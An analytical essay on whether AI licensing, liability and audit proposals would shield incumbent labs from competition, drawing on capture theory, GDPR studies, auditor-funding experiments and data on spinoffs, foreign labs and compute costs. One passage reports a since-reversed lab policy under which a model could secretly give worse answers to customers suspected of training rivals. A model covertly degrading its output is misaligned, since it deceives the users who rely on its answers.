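OpenAI and Anthropic may each be valued at about $1 trillion, but much of that value depends on future AI profits, which could disappear after a catastrophe. Alphabet would still own a profitable search business. The amount a company could pay in damages after an accident may therefore be far below its valuation beforehand.

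Foreign labs could have the greatest advantage. If Moonshot had few assets in the United States, an American court could order it to pay damages but would struggle to collect them. Weil acknowledges this problem and suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. Until China agreed to such a treaty, strict liability would burden Google more than Moonshot, even if both companies' models caused the same harm in the United States.

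## Whether these policies protect incumbents

Compulsory insurance, audits and slow permit decisions burden a start-up more than they burden Google. Critics often call such rules regulatory capture, the process by which regulation comes to serve the companies it should restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines the term more broadly as the process through which special interests affect any kind of state intervention.

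People who say these policies protect incumbents may mean that companies seek regulation to keep rivals out, that regulation favours large companies whatever its purpose, or that officials come to share the industry's outlook. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Motive, cost and outlook

The claim about motive comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He expected an industry with enough political power to use it to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

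That record shows that the board kept newcomers out, but not that the airlines wanted it to. Evidence of motive would have to come from internal documents, or from a pattern of firms lobbying for rules that burden their rivals and against rules that burden themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of campaigning for new barriers.

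The claim about cost needs no bad motive. If compliance costs a fixed $F$ a year plus $v$ for each dollar of sales, a company with sales of $q$ pays, per dollar,

$$\frac{F}{q}+v$$

The first term shrinks as the company grows. Evidence for this claim would be that fewer companies entered the market, or that the largest companies' share grew, after a rule took effect, ideally compared with a similar market that the rule did not cover.

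Officials may also adopt the industry's outlook because most of the people who could teach them how to test a frontier model work for the labs. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because innovation is fast, officials lack knowledge and resources are concentrated. Capture through shared outlook is the hardest kind to prove, since an official who agrees with OpenAI may simply think that OpenAI is right. Comparing officials' decisions before and after they had advisers from outside the industry would help.

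### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest early case against AI licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. They first argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so to enforce it governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor more data centres and cooperate more closely with each other.

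Narayanan and Kapoor's figures show how fast training costs can fall. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days. They estimate that this cost under $1 million, though at the cloud prices they quote, those 553,000 chip-hours would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They accept that requiring licences only for models above a compute threshold might be more feasible, but think this would gain a few years at most.

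This argument is good for any fixed level of capability but weaker for the frontier, where costs have kept rising and no American company could easily hide a training run.

Foreign labs are a bigger gap in incumbents' protection. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). An American licensing requirement could not have stopped Moonshot from training Kimi K3.

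A licensing requirement that foreign and criminal developers could ignore might still protect incumbents by keeping law-abiding American start-ups out of the field. That would be bad for both competition and safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect licensing to concentrate the industry, worsening five risks. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw in it affects them all. Companies that share a model can repeat its mistakes. If five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will reject that person about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same model, it could happen once in five. A few developers would decide what chatbots may say, and could sway opinion on a very large scale. Finally, licensed companies would gain more power in policy debates, where they could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

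Much of this concentration arose without licences. Thousands of apps already depended on GPT-3.5 when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Businesses can now choose among several strong open-weight models, so licensing would reduce variety most if it also stopped developers from publishing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a wide mix of academics, companies and non-profit groups to build and test advanced models.

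### Sacks, Amodei and Karpf

David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, has argued for more than a year that Anthropic's policies would protect incumbents. At first he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. By March 2026 he conceded that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological, but he told a podcast that its policies would still create barriers new companies could not overcome, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). This later claim is about the policies' effect on new companies, so it doesn't depend on the motives of Anthropic's leaders. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the leaders "aren't faking" their concern.

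Sacks responded the same way to the legislative plan that Dario Amodei published on 30 November. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove the safeguards.

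Sacks also objects to a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he says is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). He had made the same complaint in October about a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. He thought some of the bill's ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

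How much the fixed cost matters depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose risk assessments and audits cost every covered developer $10 million a year:

| Developer | Spending on AI | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that trains one model at 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 71% |
| Smallest "large developer" under the FRONTIER Act | $333 million a year, on average | 3% |
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion a year | 0.025% |

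Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP would be a low threshold if nothing else limited the rule. It could well cover an American company comparable to Motif, a Korean developer that spent about $15 million on computing for its best model. The rule's cost would hardly deter companies already spending billions to reach the frontier, and would mainly hurt smaller ones that might have grown into frontier developers.

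Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would hold up models in long queues and help China. Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But losing one of six frontier labs would matter far more than losing dozens of a city's restaurants, which customers might not notice.

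Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo reports that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, which may gain from lighter rules. But he does want AI companies to bear some responsibility. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he argued for product liability instead of an approval system. Without compulsory insurance, liability can favour companies with few assets, so this position is at least consistent with his concern for start-ups.

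Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, criticises Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay, which asked labs to let outside evaluators work inside them. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic by making its rivals adopt tests and audits that it already uses. He worries less about start-ups than about an industry that regulates itself.

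Karpf's main example is the evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would eventually apply to work there. If the evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people invested in the company's success. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

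Amodei's November plan meets part of this objection because it would legally require embedded evaluators. Anthropic's October draft bill does less to meet it. The bill would let labs pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

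Sacks thinks this draft covers too many companies, and Hashim thinks it requires too little of the largest ones. Both could be right. But if Bullock is right about cheap audits, the audits would be a small barrier to entry and poor protection against dangerous models.

### Europe's data protection law

The best recent evidence on fixed costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to both large and small companies, with only minor exemptions. Large technology companies, including Google and Facebook, had lobbied to weaken it, so any advantage it gave them did not come from a plan to exclude rivals.

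In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17% on the measure that antitrust officials use. Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook.

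By the end of 2018, both effects had disappeared for suppliers as a whole, though they partly lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The study also measures how many websites used a supplier, not its revenue. Still, it suggests a way that AI rules could help incumbents even if compliance were cheap. A hospital unsure of the law might choose OpenAI over a start-up because OpenAI looked more likely to be following it.

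Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Their economic model implies that consumers eventually lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

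The loss of new apps may matter more than the exit of existing ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps probably prevents some successes. The study's main weakness is that the law affected apps around the world, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Google's own efforts to remove poor apps from its store may also account for part of the fall.

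One person can build an app, so a legal bill of a few thousand dollars may be enough to stop it. The same bill would not deter a company training a frontier model. These studies are therefore better evidence about a broad AI rule with a low threshold than about one that applies only to companies spending $1 billion. Bank charters are closer to an AI licence, and studies by Peltzman and others found that officials' control over charters reduced entry into banking.

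### Who influences AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. Their concern is much closer to Karpf's complaint than to Sacks's.

| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it (of 17) |
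|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Seventeen interviews can show what informed people suspect, but not how often companies got the policies they wanted. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) documents that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had business affiliations that the article did not disclose, including one at Meta. Policymakers who relied on the article could not take those interests into account.

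The lobbying record also fits the fear that labs will weaken the rules better than the theory that they want strict ones. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but a month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill should have appealed to them if they wanted a barrier against start-ups.

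Anthropic's draft follows a similar pattern. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). It would first have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer. Hashim attributes this caution to the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic. The draft would also override several state safety laws, but Anthropic promised to revise that clause after criticism. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November that states should be free to go further in most areas.

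This record doesn't entirely clear the companies, because a lab can oppose a strict bill and still prefer a mild one that hinders newcomers. Incumbents can also exclude rivals without help from the state. According to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Anthropic briefly had a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers when customers seemed to be training competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers complained.

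A proposal that helps its sponsor may still be a good one. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the limits still protected the ozone layer. Congress can judge an AI rule by whether it reduces danger at a reasonable cost, whoever suggested it. It should be more suspicious of the details, such as a threshold that only the sponsor already meets or an audit method that only the sponsor already uses.

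### Exemptions

Most proposals try to protect small companies by exempting them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that simple rules with such exemptions can benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. The FRONTIER Act supports this claim fairly well, because its main duties apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

Any exemption must end by the time a company reaches the frontier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which analyses a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier tier. OpenAI says its framework should not lock in today's industry structure, but Khan points out that it specifies neither the threshold for that tier nor who pays for the audits and tests. As with ControlAI's training licence, a long wait for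 approval would probably hurt a start-up more than the expense.

An exemption based on compute also protects fewer companies each year as training becomes cheaper. An exemption based on spending avoids this problem, though inflation slowly narrows it too.

### Safeguards against capture

Independent funding has the best experimental support. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

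The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the funding alone achieved. Measuring smoke is also far easier than measuring whether an AI system will stay under control. But the experiment suggests that Anthropic's ban on payment by results would not be enough, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the lab. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have the same problem, since developers would choose them.

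A government agency funded by fees from the companies it regulates can also become lenient toward them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of the total. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their charters. The agency was notably lenient before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished it. A single AI regulator would be less exposed to this pressure, because labs could not threaten to switch to another agency.

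Published criteria make favouritism easier to see. Britain's 3G auction rules reserved a licence for a newcomer, so officials could not quietly give it to an incumbent such as Vodafone. But AI standards will need frequent changes, which gives the labs with the most expertise repeated chances to influence them. Under OpenAI's framework, the government would develop its tests with the companies being tested. Khan recommends the usual American process for binding rules, in which an agency publishes each proposed change, takes public comments and explains its decision. Large companies can afford to write more comments than anyone else, so the agency would also need its own technical staff.

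Appeal rights can help or hurt newcomers, depending on who has them. Established opium importers used their appeal rights to contest newcomers for years, whereas the DEA gives competitors no right to a hearing when a new manufacturer applies. An AI law could let refused applicants appeal quickly while giving competitors no right to challenge approvals.

Periodic review has a mixed record. Many American states require regular reviews of the boards that license occupations such as barbering. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing a licensing requirement. A fixed closing date worked better for the airlines. A 1978 law opened routes to competition and set a date for the Civil Aeronautics Board to close, which it did at the end of 1984. An AI licensing law could also expire unless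 Congress renewed it, but labs that disliked oversight could then end it by blocking the renewal.

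## Whether a smaller field stays small

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new major airlines out for decades by repeatedly refusing them. If a government shrinks the AI field only once, for instance by merging six labs into three, the number of developers may rise again.

A model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one developer enters each year and each existing developer has a 10% chance of leaving. The expected number of developers then follows

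$$N_{t+1}=0.9N_t+1$$

and tends towards ten, where entries and exits balance. If a government cuts the field from ten to three and changes nothing else, the expected number after $t$ years is

$$N_t=10-7(0.9)^t$$

The field is back to about 5.9 developers after five years. To make the reduction last, the government has to change the rate of entry or exit.

| Policy | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
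|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to three, nothing else | 5.9 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Cut to three, half as many entrants | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Cut to three, 0.3 entrants a year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No cut, 0.3 entrants a year | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3 |

Keeping the field at three developers means admitting about one new developer every three years. The same limit on entry without the initial cut eventually brings the field to the same size, but halving it takes almost twelve years.

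In practice, the rates of entry and exit would change. Closing three labs would put their researchers on the job market and their chips up for rent, and the remaining labs' higher profits would attract investors. Entry could therefore speed up just after the cut. A limit announced in advance could also cause a rush, as when Honda hurried into carmaking before Japan's bill could become law. On the other hand, three labs sharing all the customers might be much less likely to fail than ten labs would be.

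### New entrants

Matching an existing model gets cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

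These are the costs of running a model, but training a model of fixed ability also gets cheaper each year. Customers may not see the full saving. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices to build a price index that adjusts for model quality. The index fell by about half each year, far less than 13-fold. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the amount of text per task faster than the price of text fell.

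The cost of being at the frontier has meanwhile risen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A start-up with a fixed budget can therefore match a better old model each year and still fall further behind the newest one. The economist Alex Tabarrok writes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the leading labs' own models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance, which he considers one reason that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to.

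Some newcomers hope to avoid the expense. Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and compute, and its investors valued it at $6 billion (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If it succeeds, a threshold based on compute would not cover it. Larger labs might also copy its method and use far more chips, so an efficiency breakthrough would not necessarily keep it at the frontier.

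An entrant can also be a rich company that did poorly before. The Chinese business publication Caixin describes Amazon's own closed models of the past few years as mediocre. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) attributes Amazon's decision to publish the weights of its new model, Ergo, partly to competition among open models. Ergo came out on 1 December, 175 days behind the leading closed models by Raschka's measure. Unless Amazon released something better first, it would stop counting as a frontier developer under a six-month allowance on about 9 December. After entering the field, a developer has to keep spending on better models to stay in it.

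### Why imitation falls short of the frontier

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Epoch thinks a poorer lab is unlikely to close the gap with the leaders by inventing better methods, because testing a new method takes a lot of compute and the leaders can pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

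A lab that is behind could instead copy the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their own models during that time. The leaders can also copy the labs behind them, especially those that publish their weights.

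Distillation helps poorer labs the most. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Distillation transfers narrow skills to a small model much more easily than it transfers broad knowledge. A smaller model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1 itself. The smallest version scored 83.9% on that test, but only 33.8% on a broad science test, where R1 scored 71.5%.

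Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need 2.5 times what it has to match the leader. Someone else also has to build the stronger model first, so distillation is much better for following the leaders than for passing them. A small group of leaders could also keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers.

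Moonshot has done better than this argument suggests. On 23 October its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed both five days later. Epoch had not ruled out such a result, and a good test score may overstate how useful a model is. Still, an American policymaker should not count on a tenfold difference in compute to keep followers safely behind.

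### Companies founded by people who left

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab already knows which methods work and which failed, while other newcomers have to find this out themselves. Amodei and several colleagues, for example, left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and by March 2024 its Claude 3 models were competing with OpenAI's best. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind and other labs. By early 2025, xAI had trained Grok-3, one of the largest models of its day.

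Investors have since paid for many more attempts. The table lists selected funding rounds.

| Company | Founders came from | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | $13 billion (September 2025), $30 billion (February 2026) |
| Mistral | DeepMind, Meta | €1.7 billion (September 2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI and elsewhere | $2 billion (April 2025) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion (July 2025) |
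| Reflection AI | DeepMind | $2 billion (October 2025) |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google | $480 million (January 2026) |
| AMI Labs | Meta | About $1 billion (March 2026) |
| Mirendil | DeepMind | $200 million (June 2026), $1 billion (November 2026) |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion (December 2026) |

The figures for Mirendil come from *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). The figures for Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean started, come from a Financial Times report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

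Of the companies in the table, only Anthropic was among the seven top-ranked labs in September 2026. Mistral has not caught up with the leaders, and none of the other seven is known to have trained a frontier model. Their funding rounds in the table total just under $10 billion, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. It is too early to call them failures, because most are less than two years old and Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, when the frontier was much cheaper to reach.

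Several of the spinoffs are not trying to build a general-purpose model. Dean's company wants to speed up scientific research. Emulate, founded by former DeepMind researchers, works on world models, which learn to simulate an environment. In September it was in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina (2026), *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). The OpenAI researcher Miles Wang left to start a drug-discovery company, reportedly valued at $2 billion (Dina (2026), *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). A count of well-funded spinoffs therefore greatly overstates the number of likely frontier developers. Ineffable Intelligence is a more serious candidate. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, wants to use similar methods there to build superintelligence, and investors value the company at $5 billion (Kahn (2026),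 *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

A spinoff normally adds a developer without removing one. Meta lost researchers to Mistral in 2023 and still released Llama 2, which SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier. The parent may even help the spinoff; Google, for example, is one of Mirendil's investors.

Employment law in California does little to prevent any of this. The state refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, including, since 2024, those that employees signed in other states. The main exception is for owners who sell their share of a business. If the government bought out a lab, it might be able to hold the founders to non-competes, though probably not hundreds of engineers with small shareholdings. Trade secret law still bars departing employees from taking code or documents, but not from using their general skill.

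Other places allow more non-competes. English courts enforce those that are reasonable in length and scope, and Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule and the commission later dropped its appeal.

Congress could override California's ban on noncompete agreements and make frontier researchers wait a year before joining or starting a rival. Much of what they knew would be out of date by then, because the rankings in this field change within weeks. The rule would also make it harder for employees to leave a lab they thought was reckless, and for careful labs to hire them.

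### Foreign labs and open weights

A limit in one country leaves foreign developers free to continue, so it matters how far behind they are. Most estimates of that gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which roughly compares Chinese labs with American ones because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

How far open models lag depends a good deal on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. On hacking, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Barry tested its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

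| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

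The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that some open models score higher on well-known tests partly because they were prepared for them. AISI had earlier measured a hacking gap of six to ten months, so that gap had been narrowing. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

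All of these figures measure the time since a closed model first reached the follower's present level, which may be shorter or longer than the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. They also rise each day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not become worse.

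Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at three to five months in July, down from six to nine. It attributed Moonshot's progress to scaling up known methods, whereas DeepSeek got close to the frontier in early 2025 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies. Other labs can repeat Moonshot's approach if they have enough chips.

The Chinese labs are short of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity.

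Publishing the weights is partly a way around this shortage. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that other companies can then run Kimi on their own chips, so the model can spread further than Moonshot's data centres would allow. But Moonshot itself still needs chips to train its next model, and American rules on renting them abroad have been stricter since November. Smugglers still get some chips into China, and trade data suggest that they moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

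Export controls have not stopped Chinese labs from entering the field. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese developers hurried to build their own models, many with open weights, after ChatGPT came out a month after the controls began. The controls may have kept these labs behind, but Moonshot and Z.ai were both among the top six in July 2026.

American businesses already use such models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of the software company Kong as saying that use of open-weight models surged because the flagship models are "too expensive". Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian says cheaper models can do routine work for as little as one-fiftieth of the price. If the United States cut its field to three developers and prices rose, more customers would probably switch to Kimi. Moonshot would earn little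 from those who ran the weights themselves, but it would gain some paying customers and much of the influence that the excluded American labs had lost.

A limit in one country would also miss some of the danger. GLM-5.3 is months behind the leading models at hacking, yet it took security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users and turned them into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for such risks but reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Congress could forbid American companies from using foreign weights, but while that ban would be fairly easy to enforce against a cloud company, it would be nearly impossible to enforce against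 someone who had already downloaded a copy.

### What keeps the field small without a policy

The market may limit the field more effectively than any of these policies. Mirendil is one of the best-funded new labs of 2026, yet the $1.2 billion it has raised would cover only about eleven days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

Even a company with the money may have to wait for chips and electricity. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI expects its data centres' capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. New power plants and grid connections often take years, and a start-up has to compete for them with companies that can sign contracts worth tens of billions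 of dollars.

Some labs stop competing at the frontier without closing. Inflection trained a model that is on Epoch AI's list of the largest. In 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and Inflection gave up frontier development. Amazon did much the same with Adept, another start-up, a few months later. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon had to acquire the start-up. A lab's chips can also become more valuable than its models. Anthropic is paying SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to use the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, though SpaceX has kept training models as well.

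The leaders' advantage could grow if AI does more of the research, because a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model. But the advantage could shrink if the leaders' spending levelled off, because the cost of reaching the frontier would stop rising and better algorithms and chips would keep lowering it. Epoch AI doubts that the leaders can keep quadrupling their computing power for many more years unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

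These forces make a policy's effect hard to judge. If only three companies could afford to build the next generation of models, a cap of three would change nothing at first, and its supporters might credit it with a result that chip prices had caused. The cap would have an effect only once a fourth company could afford to enter, which is also when the pressure to lift it would be greatest.

### What a lasting limit would require

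A lasting limit has to apply to every source of entry, including start-ups, spinoffs, foreign labs and existing companies like Amazon. The amount of surveillance needed, like the choice of compute threshold, depends on the limit's purpose. Officials need to watch only the largest training runs to keep the number of developers at the very frontier small, but they have to watch smaller and smaller clusters to contain a particular dangerous capability.

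Suppose, as before, that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that better algorithms cut this threefold a year. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times8.64\times10^{6}}\approx29{,}000\ \text{H100s}$$

The same developer would need fewer than 10,000 H100s within a year, about 3,200 in two years and 360 in four. Officials can reliably spot only clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more in satellite images, so within a year they would depend on chip sales records, cloud companies' customer data and inspections of ordinary data centres. Even these checks would not be enough once someone published the weights of such a model, since the best open models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI.

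An international limit would need the United States and China first, because together they have received about 82% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. If that split holds for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, other countries received about 3.6 million, or about twice OpenAI's capacity at the time. If the United States and China each agreed to allow only three frontier labs, a company in a third country could rent or buy enough chips to become the seventh, unless chipmakers refused to supply it or its government joined the agreement.

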